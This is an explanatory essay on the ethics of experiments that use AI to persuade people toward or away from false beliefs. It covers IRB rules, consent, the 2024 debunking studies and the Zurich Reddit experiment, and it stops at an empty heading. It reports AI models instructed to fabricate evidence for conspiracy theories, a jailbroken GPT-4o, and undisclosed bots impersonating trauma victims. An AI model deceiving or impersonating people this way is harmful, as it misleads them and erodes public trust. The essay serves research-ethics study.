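# Testing AI persuasion toward false or harmful beliefs under ethics review

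## How persuasion experiments work and what an ethics board must decide

Research on AI persuasion measures how much a conversation with an AI system changes what a person believes or intends to do. In truth-ward persuasion, the system argues for the claim that the evidence best supports, for instance that a popular conspiracy theory is wrong. In falsehood-ward persuasion, it argues for a claim that the evidence contradicts. Falsehood-ward experiments can show what someone who wanted to mislead the public could do with such a system. They also expose volunteers to the very harm the researchers are worried about, so an ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB), usually examines the plan before anyone takes part.

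Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe one such volunteer in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. This person had heard that the government spreads "chemtrails" (chemicals supposedly hidden in the trails behind aircraft) to control behavior, and rated the claim 49 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for the theory. It endorsed the claim and supplied fabricated evidence. By the end, the participant was writing about the need to stand up to people in power, and then rated the claim 99. In a further conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, and the rating fell to 10.

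This is an extreme case, since the average rise in that experiment was about 12 points. But nobody could know beforehand how many participants would react this way, or whether a correction would work on them. The researchers had to explain in advance why running the experiment was acceptable.

### The experiment

In the basic procedure, a participant rates a belief, talks with a chatbot, and rates the belief again. In four experiments that Costello and colleagues ran with 3,996 American adults, each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and gave reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated on the 0–100 slider. Only people whose rating was above 25 and below 75 continued. The participant's description then opened the chat, so the model addressed their version of the theory from the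 start. The conversation ended after the participant had sent ten messages, or earlier if they pressed a button that appeared after the second message. Most people sent four or five messages, about 120 words in total, while the model produced roughly 820 to 2,580 words, depending on the experiment.

Half the participants, chosen at random before the chat, talked to a model that argued for their theory, which the researchers call "bunking". The other half talked to a model that argued against it, or "debunking". An experiment that randomly assigns both directions has a two-way design. Random assignment matters because people who seek out arguments for a conspiracy theory differ in many ways from people who seek out arguments against it. If participants chose their own side, those differences would be mixed with the chatbot's effect.

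The restriction to unsure participants serves a similar purpose. Convinced believers and convinced skeptics differ psychologically, so testing debunking on believers and bunking on skeptics would compare two populations as well as two kinds of argument. Unsure participants also have room to move in both directions, whereas someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90. However, results from people in the middle don't show how a chatbot would affect a firm believer or a firm skeptic.

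To compare the two arms, researchers need a common measure of success. Costello and colleagues use direction-aligned change, which counts movement as positive when it goes the way the model argued:

aligned change = *s* × (rating after − rating before), where *s* is +1 for bunking and −1 for debunking.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50. Ana talks with a bunking model and ends at 62, so her aligned change is +1 × 12 = 12. Ben talks with a debunking model and ends at 38, so his aligned change is −1 × −12 = 12. Their raw changes average to zero, which would suggest the conversations had no effect, but their aligned changes average to 12. If Ben had ended at 55 instead, his aligned change would be −5, because he would have moved away from the side the model argued for.

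A before-and-after difference alone does not prove that the chatbot caused the change. People's ratings may shift because they spent a few minutes thinking about the subject, or because they answer the same question differently the second time. The standard way to measure this drift is to include a control group whose members rate the belief twice but hear no argument about it. Including a group that hears the opposite argument also helps, but only partly.

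Suppose bunking and debunking each shift belief by 10 points in the intended direction, and every participant also becomes 3 points more doubtful for reasons unrelated to the arguments. The bunking arm then shows an aligned change of 7 points and the debunking arm one of 13. The arms still differ by 20 points, so the experiment correctly measures how much the model's side matters. But it makes debunking look nearly twice as strong as bunking when the two are equally strong. In general, a drift of *d* points shifts the difference between the two aligned changes by 2*d* but doesn't change their sum. Researchers therefore need to know that the drift is small before they can tell whether AI persuades people more easily toward truth or toward falsehood.

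Costello and colleagues included no control group because earlier studies with the same procedure had found essentially no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. That result is decent evidence that rating a belief twice on the slider does little to change it, but weaker evidence about the effect of dwelling on one's own conspiracy theory, which an unrelated chat doesn't prompt people to do.

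### Weighing the risk

American boards follow a federal policy called the Common Rule. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Much of its work depends on the concept of minimal risk, which means that the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort a study may cause are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

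The comparison with daily life is hard to apply to an AI that argues for a falsehood. A board could reasonably treat one more exposure to chemtrail claims as ordinary, since many people already see them online or hear them from relatives. But an AI can fabricate new evidence in response to each doubt, which a relative can rarely do. The board must also judge the probability and magnitude of harm before the study produces any data, so it has to rely on earlier experiments that may have used weaker models.

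Institutions add their own interpretations of minimal risk. To qualify under the University of Portland's *Minimal Risk*, a project must, among other things, neither cause nor attempt to cause long-term, significant negative change in participants' behavior, including their attitudes toward themselves and others. In a bunking experiment, researchers try to make a belief less accurate. Whether they are attempting a long-term change depends on what happens after the second rating, so they include the correction in the plan from the beginning.

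Even a study that poses only minimal risk must meet other conditions for approval. The criteria in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, require a sound design that does not expose people to unnecessary risk. The remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to any benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge. Participants gain little from hearing invented evidence about aircraft, so the knowledge must provide nearly all the justification for a study that tries to persuade people toward false beliefs. A bad design is therefore an ethical problem as well as a scientific one. If the sample is too small to answer the question, participants take on risk without producing the knowledge that would justify it.

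Under one clause of these criteria, the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings as risks of the study. The copy that The Chicago School publishes gives effects on public policy as the example. A board should therefore not refuse a study of bunking because a propagandist might read the paper and copy its prompts. The board should still count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favor. This imbalance is meant to keep boards from vetoing research whose conclusions they dislike. A board that follows the clause leaves journals, funders and researchers to deal with the misuse of persuasion findings.

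A study can also harm people outside it while it is running. A participant who leaves the chat convinced may pass the theory on to a friend within the hour, and that harm comes from the experiment itself rather than from any later use of its findings. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify and try to minimize risks to people who are not subjects of a study but may be affected by it. This recommendation is not part of the regulation. Costello and colleagues took a similar precaution in their fourth experiment, which tested whether bunking changes what people post online. Participants wrote mock posts and said how likely they would be to share them, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy claims for the study.

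### Consent and deception

Informed consent ordinarily means that volunteers learn a study's purpose, procedures and risks before they agree to take part. In persuasion research, full disclosure can change the result, because people who know that a chatbot is about to argue for something false may resist it in ways that unsuspecting people would not.

US law offers researchers two main routes around this difficulty. One is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which frees a study from most of the policy's requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and the researchers must collect their data through written or spoken answers or through recordings. Unless the data are anonymous or would be harmless if disclosed, a board must carry out a limited review of how the researchers protect them. The intervention must be brief,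 harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation gives mild examples, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles in a noisy room. SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017) explains that a full review would add little protection because the risk is low and prior agreement respects the participant's autonomy.

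If researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of a study, the exemption applies only when the participants have agreed in advance to take part, knowing that they will be unaware of or misled about its nature or purposes. Psychologists call this authorized deception.

The condition covers deception about the research, but does not clearly cover deception about other subjects, such as fabricated evidence about chemtrails. On a literal reading, researchers could have a chatbot lie at length without triggering the condition, as long as they were honest about the study itself. On a broader reading, participants who think the chatbot is neutral when it has been instructed to persuade them are mistaken about the purpose of the research. Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent statement that information in the study might not be accurate, and did not hide that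 the participants were talking to an AI. The ethics committee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology deemed all four experiments exempt. Under either reading, the intervention must still be harmless and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect, so a board can exempt a bunking study only if it predicts that the false belief will not persist.

When a study does not qualify for the exemption, the board may still waive consent or let researchers withhold some of what they would normally disclose. The older version of the rule, reproduced in the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure*, allowed this only if the research involved no more than minimal risk, the waiver did not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare, the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and participants would receive further pertinent information afterwards whenever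 appropriate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) adds a condition about the use of identifiable data.

Evidence can help a board judge practicability. In the original debunking experiments, researchers told participants that they would be talking with a neutral AI. *Just the Facts* (Costello and Pennycook, 2026) reports that debunking still worked when participants knew that the AI aimed to persuade them, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. This makes it hard to argue that a debunking study needs to hide its purpose. The result may not hold for bunking, because a warning might do more to weaken an argument that depends on invented evidence.

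Professional codes also restrict deception. The American Psychological Association's (APA) 1982 wording, in Athabasca University's *Principle E*, required investigators to decide whether a study's prospective value justified the deception, check whether they could use another procedure, and give participants a sufficient explanation as soon as possible. A companion text, Athabasca University's *Principle H*, covers debriefing, the explanation that follows data collection. It required investigators to try to remove any misconceptions that had arisen and, if they had good reason to delay, to watch for damaging consequences in the meantime. The APA's present code, reprinted in Texas State University's *Research Ethics*, covers deception in Standard 8.07 and debriefing in Standard 8.08. It keeps the tests of value and alternatives, and prohibits deceiving people about research that is likely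 to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

The test of alternatives applies directly to experiments that persuade people toward false beliefs. If a system's measured power to persuade people toward the truth reliably predicted its power to persuade them away from it, researchers could run only the first kind of study and infer the results of the second. They would then have no good reason to expose anyone to a fabricated case for chemtrails. If the prediction fails, the harmless study can't replace the risky one.

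Canada has a comparable system in its Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2). The Lumen Learning textbook lists informed consent, deception and debriefing among the topics that TCPS 2 and the APA code share. Online experiments can easily recruit across borders, and the Common Rule leaves foreign protections in force. For studies abroad, a US agency may accept the host country's procedures in place of its own if they protect participants at least as well.

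### Who falls outside review

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Common Rule covers research on people that a US federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, provided that the agency has adopted the policy. A persuasion study that an AI company funds itself can therefore fall outside the rule if no federal agency supports or regulates it. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical investigations, but a study of arguments about chemtrails would not normally count as one. State law may impose further duties, which the Common Rule leaves in place.

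The definitions narrow the coverage further. "Research" means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company that tests a chatbot's persuasiveness only to tune its product could argue that it is not doing research. Authorized intelligence and defense operations do not count as research. A "human subject" is a living individual, so a test of whether one model can persuade another does not need board review.

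These provisions remain in place. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, current to June 5, 2026, lists the same sections on coverage, exemptions, approval and consent. University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, updated June 3, 2026, gives the same definition of minimal risk.

Collaborating with a university brings some outside research under ethics review. Four of the nine people who wrote the bunking paper work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and a university's committee reviewed the experiments. A company that ran the same conversations alone, with its own money and paid volunteers, might have had no federal duty to submit the plan for review.

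## Arguments for and against leading participants into false beliefs

Whether or not the law requires a review, someone has to decide whether it is right to lead volunteers into believing something false. The case against doing so rests on four premises:

1. Some participants will come to believe a falsehood.
2. Believing it will harm them or other people.
3. The researchers cannot reliably undo that harm.
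4. The researchers could learn the same thing in a safer way.

If all four are true of a planned study, it is hard to see how a board could approve it. How many are true depends on the falsehood, and the number differs considerably between a wrong answer to a trivia question, a false claim about a vaccine and a false claim of election fraud.

### The premises and three kinds of falsehood

Researchers have tried to produce all three kinds of belief. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had an AI tell people whether trivia statements and news headlines were true, and about half of what it told them was deceptive. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments in which people read misinformation about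 COVID-19 vaccines or voter fraud. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who read the vaccine misinformation than among those who read something unrelated. The voter fraud misinformation had no such effect in the full sample.

So a board can't assume that participants will believe what they hear. But these participants read a fixed text, which can't answer their doubts, and a chatbot may be more persuasive. Whether participants end up with a false belief also depends on what counts as believing. In the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, the participant who went from 49 to 99 on chemtrails clearly came to hold a falsehood, while someone who goes from 50 to 62 has become more open to one.

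False beliefs differ widely in how much harm they can do. A participant who leaves a study with a wrong idea about the color of flight recorders will probably come to little harm, but one who leaves afraid of a vaccine may skip a dose, fall ill and infect a relative who never agreed to take part. One more person believing that an election was stolen does little harm to that person or the country, but the belief becomes dangerous when many people share it or when one of them threatens an election official. A study with a thousand participants will probably not lead to either, but an ethics board has to consider how bad the outcome could be as well as how likely it is.

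Correcting false beliefs at the end of a study seems to work best on the beliefs that matter least. Clayton and colleagues found that the usual closing notice corrected harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, but often failed on vaccines and, among Republicans, on elections. Even a good correction fails for some participants. If a vaccine argument made 140 of 1,000 participants hesitant and the correction worked on nine in ten of them, 14 would remain hesitant.

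A correction may also leave some of the harm uncorrected. Costello and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that the conversation had not discussed. They measured general conspiracy belief before and after the conversation but not after the correction, when they asked only about the theory discussed. *Unringing the bell*, a paper on debriefing after false-memory experiments, warns that learning of the deception may itself make people feel foolish or betrayed, and that they may then trust science less.

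The premise about safer methods has a close parallel in medicine. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or a drug. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare such trials with experiments that expose people to conspiracy theories or other online harms. Under medical guidelines, researchers should verify that no other method would give equivalent results and document failed attempts to use one. They should also use the lowest effective dose of the pathogen, monitor volunteers closely, and take measures to stop the infection from spreading to others. Sen and colleagues offer the comparison as a starting point for discussion, not as a settled code.

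Some safeguards from medical studies carry over easily to persuasion studies. Researchers can reduce exposure by shortening the conversation, and they can keep participants from spreading a claim by asking for mock posts instead of real ones. But doctors can measure a dose before they give it, while researchers do not know beforehand what a chatbot will claim, because it composes its argument in response to the participant.

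Testing an AI's ability to persuade people of wrong trivia answers is safer than testing it with vaccine myths, but it is doubtful that the first test could replace the second, because most people have no stake in trivia and few prior opinions about it. Whether experiments that persuade people toward true beliefs could serve instead depends on how similar persuasion toward truth is to persuasion toward falsehood.

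The case against leading participants into false beliefs is weak for trivia, because there is little harm to undo. It is strongest for vaccines, where beliefs shift, the harm can be physical, and ordinary corrections are unreliable. Election fraud falls in between. It is doubtful that false claims about it affect most people, but corrections are unlikely to work on those already inclined to believe them.

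### False beliefs and harmful beliefs

Whether an AI's statements are false is a separate question from whether they cause harm. People often object to these studies because the AI says false things, but a board that checks only for falsehood will block some harmless studies and approve some harmful ones.

Many false beliefs are harmless. *Unringing the bell* contrasts coming to remember a green car as blue, as people do in eyewitness experiments, with coming to believe that vaccines are dangerous or that an elected official is untrustworthy. The same falsehood can also be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes an experiment that showed people medical myths, including some about treating high blood pressure, and corrected the myths straight after the measurements. A young person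 with normal blood pressure could believe such a myth for years without harm, but a patient who believed it might stop taking their tablets that week. Medical challenge trials screen volunteers because risk varies between people in this way, and a persuasion study could do the same.

True statements can also cause harm. An AI could scare someone out of getting a vaccine by describing a real side effect without saying that it is very rare. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points on average. Forbidding the chatbot to lie would therefore reduce the risk of such a study but not eliminate it.

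An experiment can also harm participants by teaching them to rely on a source that has given them false information, whatever they end up believing about the claim itself. Participants who had just heard a case for a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than before, and their trust rose more than that of participants who had heard the case against.

### The case for running the experiments

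Defenders of these studies can argue that a few minutes of exposure to a false claim, followed by a rebuttal, may add little to the risk people already face outside the laboratory, where they meet such claims without any later correction.

A conversation with an AI only partly repeats what participants would have seen online. In the conspiracy experiments, participants named the theory themselves, so they had already heard of it, but they reported that the chatbot also told them things they had not heard before. People who talked to the jailbroken GPT-4o (a version with its safeguards removed) rated the amount of new information at an average of 6.15 out of 10 when the chatbot argued for the theory and 5.14 when it argued against.

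There is also a moral objection, which would hold even if the study's exposure were identical to everyday exposure. Researchers are not entitled to add to a harm just because people often encounter it. Colds are common, but a scientist may not infect a stranger on a bus. A scientist may infect a volunteer in a challenge trial because the volunteer has agreed and will receive care afterward. Everyday exposure helps estimate how much risk a study adds, but it does not determine who may impose that risk.

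A better argument for the experiments is that they measure how well safeguards work. Costello and colleagues found that instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, while arguing against them worked about as well as before. To know whether a safeguard protects people, a developer has to know how much the model would have changed their beliefs without it, and measuring that requires trying to persuade people. Finding out whether a model would argue for a conspiracy theory at all does not require persuading anyone. The researchers tested this with an automated evaluator that judged the model's first substantive reply.

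Other misinformation research supports the claim that a brief, corrected exposure can be safe. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after they had read fake news stories about COVID-19 and received a detailed debriefing. False beliefs and false memories had declined, and small effects on planned health behavior had disappeared. Participants also became less likely to believe fake stories they had not seen before. This resistance looks like a modest equivalent of the immunity that, as Sen and colleagues note, volunteers in medical challenge trials sometimes gain.

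*Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023), a fake-news study that a university board approved, acknowledges the risk to readers in its ethics statement and cites earlier work in which such studies did not significantly increase long-term susceptibility. This evidence is reassuring about the average participant, but it does not rule out lasting harm to a few, and it comes from written stories rather than a chatbot that adapts to each reader.

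### Ethical problems with persuading people toward the truth

Many researchers avoid these difficulties by having the AI argue only for the accurate view. This removes the most obvious danger, but they are still using a machine to try to change what people think.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a survey of research on AI persuasion, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion uses open argument, so people understand why they changed their minds and can endorse the change. Manipulation works covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The distinction concerns the method, so leading someone to a true belief can still be manipulative. The original debunking experiments, which presented the persuader as a neutral AI, may have used good arguments, but the participants did not know the purpose of the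 conversation. Jones and Bergen also doubt that the two methods can be sharply separated, since a selective use of facts could count as either.

A model can also make false claims when it argues for a true conclusion. Costello and colleagues allowed their models to invent evidence whether they were arguing for or against conspiracy theories, except in the experiment that required accuracy. According to an automated fact-check, 11.8% of the jailbroken model's claims against conspiracy theories were false, as were 4.5% of the standard model's. In the first three experiments, only people who had heard the case for a theory received the corrective conversation, so some of the others presumably left with a more accurate belief but a made-up reason for it. The fourth experiment gave both groups the correction, and the debunking effect persisted after people learned the truth about the evidence.

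Researchers may also be mistaken about what is true, which is a harder problem. Jones and Bergen warn that any working notion of truth is provisional and likely to reflect the research community's biases. The fact-check in the conspiracy experiments rated 91% of participants' theories false and 2% true. If those ratings were right, the AI argued against a true theory with roughly 40 of the 2,000 or so people in the debunking arms.

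Danry and colleagues illustrate their trivia items with the statement that the black box in a plane is black, which they mark as true. The "honest" explanation says that the box has matte black paint, and the "deceptive" one says that it is bright orange so that searchers can find it. Flight recorders are in fact orange. Either the labels in the illustration are reversed or the "honest" AI gave participants false information, even though the researchers had each checked the explanations independently after instruction from a professional fact-checker.

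A debriefing can itself overstate the evidence on a serious subject. In one of the improved debriefings that Clayton and colleagues tested, participants had to click a button to affirm a text that included the sentence "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab." The origin of the virus has remained in dispute, and saying that there is *no* evidence is much stronger than saying that the evidence is weak. A participant with reasonable doubts about that sentence would still have had to affirm it.

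*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) discusses people who resisted the AI in the original debunking study, drawing on the study's transcripts. Some participants who said they had not changed their minds were merely unimpressed, while others were angry at being argued with by a computer, and one told it to take a hike. Wardle and colleagues suggest that such conversations may have strengthened the original belief, or may teach people to distrust chatbots in general. The transcripts show anger but don't establish that beliefs grew stronger, and Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute how often corrections backfire.

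Wardle and colleagues also worry about privacy. Participants tell the chatbot about their health, politics and suspicions, and researchers often publish the transcripts so that others can check the results. Removing names may not protect the privacy of someone who has described their life in detail. Wardle and colleagues also propose an independent advisory board for choosing which beliefs an AI should try to change, because a research team that considers its own view obviously correct is poorly placed to decide whether other people need persuading.

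### What ethics boards have decided

Boards have let researchers test all three kinds of falsehood. The committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) exempted both the conspiracy experiments (number E-6485) and the study of deceptive explanations (E-3754), the latter as a benign behavioral intervention. George Washington University's board approved the vaccine and election experiments by Clayton and colleagues.

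The two MIT exemptions covered very different treatment of participants. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers warned participants beforehand and gave everyone who had heard the case for a theory a point-by-point rebuttal afterwards. The opening notice quoted by Danry and colleagues said the researchers would ask about "attitudes towards information and AI systems" but didn't mention deception. The closing notice told participants that some of the feedback had been "simply deceptive" but didn't identify which, so a person who had rated 20 statements could not tell from it which answers to forget. Unless participants agreed beforehand to be misled, the study fits the exemption only if false statements about headlines and trivia do not count as deception about the research.

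Researchers often keep their warnings to participants vague on purpose. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), some of the chatbots made up statistics to strengthen their arguments. The user agreement warned that language models sometimes "hallucinate", or make things up, but participants learned only at the end that the fabrication was deliberate. The researchers explain that a clearer warning might have changed the results. Still, "hallucinate" suggests an accident, so participants had not quite agreed to deliberate fabrication.

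British reviewers have accepted another kind of concealment. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent but did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. A committee at the Oxford Internet Institute approved the research, as did the Research Assurance Board of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

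Published refusals are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that boards rarely refuse, because rejected studies seldom lead to a paper and researchers who expect a refusal may never submit the plan. Papers usually don't identify the changes that a board demanded. Readers can sometimes see a choice that the researchers made themselves, such as the mock posts in the conspiracy experiments. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, which deals with experiments that make people feel excluded, recommends that researchers who use an unpleasant method publish their reasons. If persuasion researchers did the same, outsiders could at least see which alternatives they had considered.

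### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

One case left a public record of a committee asking for changes. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) reports that researchers tested AI-written replies there between November 2024 and March 2025. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments. The researchers didn't tell the users or the volunteer moderators about the experiment until it was over.

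Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to a moderators' statement to users quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Another language model inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories so that the replies could be tailored to them. The prompt for this step, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

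The central complaint was that users had not consented. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. The second point has some force if the worry is about false beliefs, since the AI opposed whatever a user had posted, true or false. But it does not answer the complaint about consent, because users had asked other people for arguments, on a forum that bans undisclosed AI, and no one had asked them to take part in research. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist whom Horizons interviewed, says that participants must be told about a study's risks even when they are low.

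The experiment may also have harmed people who never received one of the replies. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking with people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Debriefing individual participants would not repair any loss of trust across the forum.

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a University of Zurich researcher presented the project to the university's ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the only one with AI bots. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was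 not legally binding, and Retraction Watch reports that the researchers did not follow it. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September and begun the experiment afterwards, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

In their statement, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *META* (2025), the moderators say that the researchers also changed the study's design. The committee had authorized arguments based on values, they say, but the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it. If so, the committee had no chance to weigh the risks of personalized arguments.

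The moderators also disputed that the experiment was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users who had not consented. This would be a safer way to learn some of the same things, such as how good an AI's arguments are. It could not fully replace the experiment, because researchers cannot tell from old posts whether the writers would have changed their minds. But the moderators' objection did not depend on there being an alternative, since they held that even a well-designed study would be unethical if conducted as this experiment was.

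After the complaint, the principal investigator received a formal warning, but the university at first defended publication, saying that the project gave important insights and that the risks were minimal. The researchers later apologized and chose not to publish. The university's response was thus more mixed than Wardle and colleagues suggest when they take its speed as a sign that research of this type cannot be tolerated. The committee intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand. But it had already told these researchers to inform participants and obey the forum's rules, and it had no power to make them do either.

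## Studies that persuade only toward accurate or consensus views

In a direction-restricted design, researchers let the AI argue only one way, usually toward the accurate or consensus view. This lowers the risk to participants, but it does not directly measure how well the same system would argue for a falsehood.

### Forms of the restricted design

The simplest form is debunking only. Researchers find people who hold a false belief and have the AI argue against it.

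In another form, the AI argues for a position that most scientists or public health bodies support, whether or not the participant disagrees with it. Jones and Bergen describe one such experiment by Karinshak and colleagues, who compared messages favoring COVID-19 vaccination written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with similar messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On a scale from −2 to 2, unvaccinated participants' attitudes toward the vaccine averaged +0.5 with GPT-3's messages and −0.39 with the agency's. Researchers who use this form have to distinguish what the consensus covers from what it doesn't. For example, scientists can largely agree that a vaccine is safe without agreeing that governments should make it compulsory.

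Researchers can also avoid falsehoods and harmful topics altogether. Phuong and colleagues at Google had chatbots ask people to give part of a £20 bonus to charity. Participants who talked to the most successful model gave £4, compared with £2.50 among people who had no conversation. People can donate without believing anything false, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could make someone believe a falsehood.

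Researchers have since applied debunking and consensus arguments to other subjects. Wardle and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Czarnek and colleagues on climate change denial and by Gullison and Fu on vaccine hesitancy. Most of this work follows the pattern of a 2024 debunking study.

### The 2024 debunking experiments

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as the need to feel certain, in control or unusual. If that is right, evidence should do little to change them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed instead that earlier corrections had failed because they were not tailored to each believer. Believers often know a lot about their theory and differ in which evidence convinced them, so a standard rebuttal tends to miss the points that matter to a particular person. A language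 model can respond to those points directly.

In their first experiment, in January 2024, the researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one sentence for the participant to rate, as in the later bunking experiments. Of the 1,190 people who began the survey, the researchers analyzed only the 774 who had described a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at least 50, and received an accurate summary.

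The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of participants to a debunking conversation. The model received each participant's theory, reasons and rating, then tried to change their mind over three rounds of messages. The rest formed the control group and talked with the AI about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. All participants knew they were talking with an AI. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

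The control group is especially important because the study admitted only people with high ratings. Some of them would rate their theory lower a few minutes later simply because ratings fluctuate, an effect called regression to the mean.

Belief fell by 21.4% in the debunking group and by 1.0% in the control group. After adjusting for initial ratings, the researchers estimated that debunking lowered belief by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval, 13.8 to 19.7).

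In this experiment, participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before describing their own, which might have prompted some of them to name a theory they did not really believe. The second experiment omitted the list and started with 2,286 Americans, of whom 64.6% described a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 19.4% after debunking and by 2.9% in the control group, for an estimated effect of 12.3 points (interval 10.1 to 14.7). Together, the two experiments included 2,190 believers. The estimated effect was 11.0 points (interval 5.9 to 16.1) in a smaller experiment with less attentive participants from another survey supplier.

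The drop of about 20% is relative to the initial rating, so someone who started at 80 would end at 64, still closer to believing the theory than to rejecting it. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Many of the others in the debunking group became less certain but stayed at or above it.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found that their beliefs had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points (interval −2.24 to 2.31). People who drop out of a follow-up may differ from those who stay, so the researchers also calculated the effect by pessimistically assuming that the missing 14% had fully returned to their original beliefs. The effect was still 12.7 points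 (interval 9.5 to 15.9).

Debunking also worked on politically charged theories, lowering belief by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points for those about the COVID-19 pandemic. It worked less well on people who considered the theory highly important to their worldview. Among those who gave the highest importance rating, the effect was 5.8 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be close to zero. People who trusted AI and institutions more changed their minds more.

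The conversations affected other beliefs too. Average belief in the 15 popular theories fell by about 3 points after debunking and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. In the second experiment, participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. An ethics board would see these side effects as good, but would count similar ones against a study that argued for a conspiracy theory. MIT's committee considered the debunking studies minimal risk and exempted them.

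### How accurate the debunking was

The debunking prompt, which Wardle and colleagues reprint, told the model to use simple language, work from participants' own reasoning and "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing their theory, but it did not tell the model to be accurate.

Even so, the model's claims seem to have been mostly accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from example conversations covering the 11 main groups of theories, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The sample is small, and if the claims were independent, finding no false ones would be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 2%. Even at that rate, the experiments would be tests of mostly accurate argument.

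In about 1.2% of cases, participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA program of experiments on people. The model still had instructions to argue against the theory, so its task was to persuade them of something false. Debunking produced no detectable fall in belief among these participants. The estimate was a rise of 6.5 points, with an interval from −39 to 52.

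Costello, Pennycook and Rand also report that this effect differed significantly from the effect on false theories, by 20.6 points (interval 8.0 to 33.1). That contrast deserves little weight. The interval for a difference between two separate estimates should normally be at least as wide as the wider of their two intervals, yet this one is much narrower than the interval for true conspiracies alone. Even a reliable difference would have two possible explanations. The model may have argued that MK Ultra was not real and failed to convince anyone, or it may have conceded that MK Ultra was real. Only the first would show that people resist arguments for a falsehood.

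### Contested political issues

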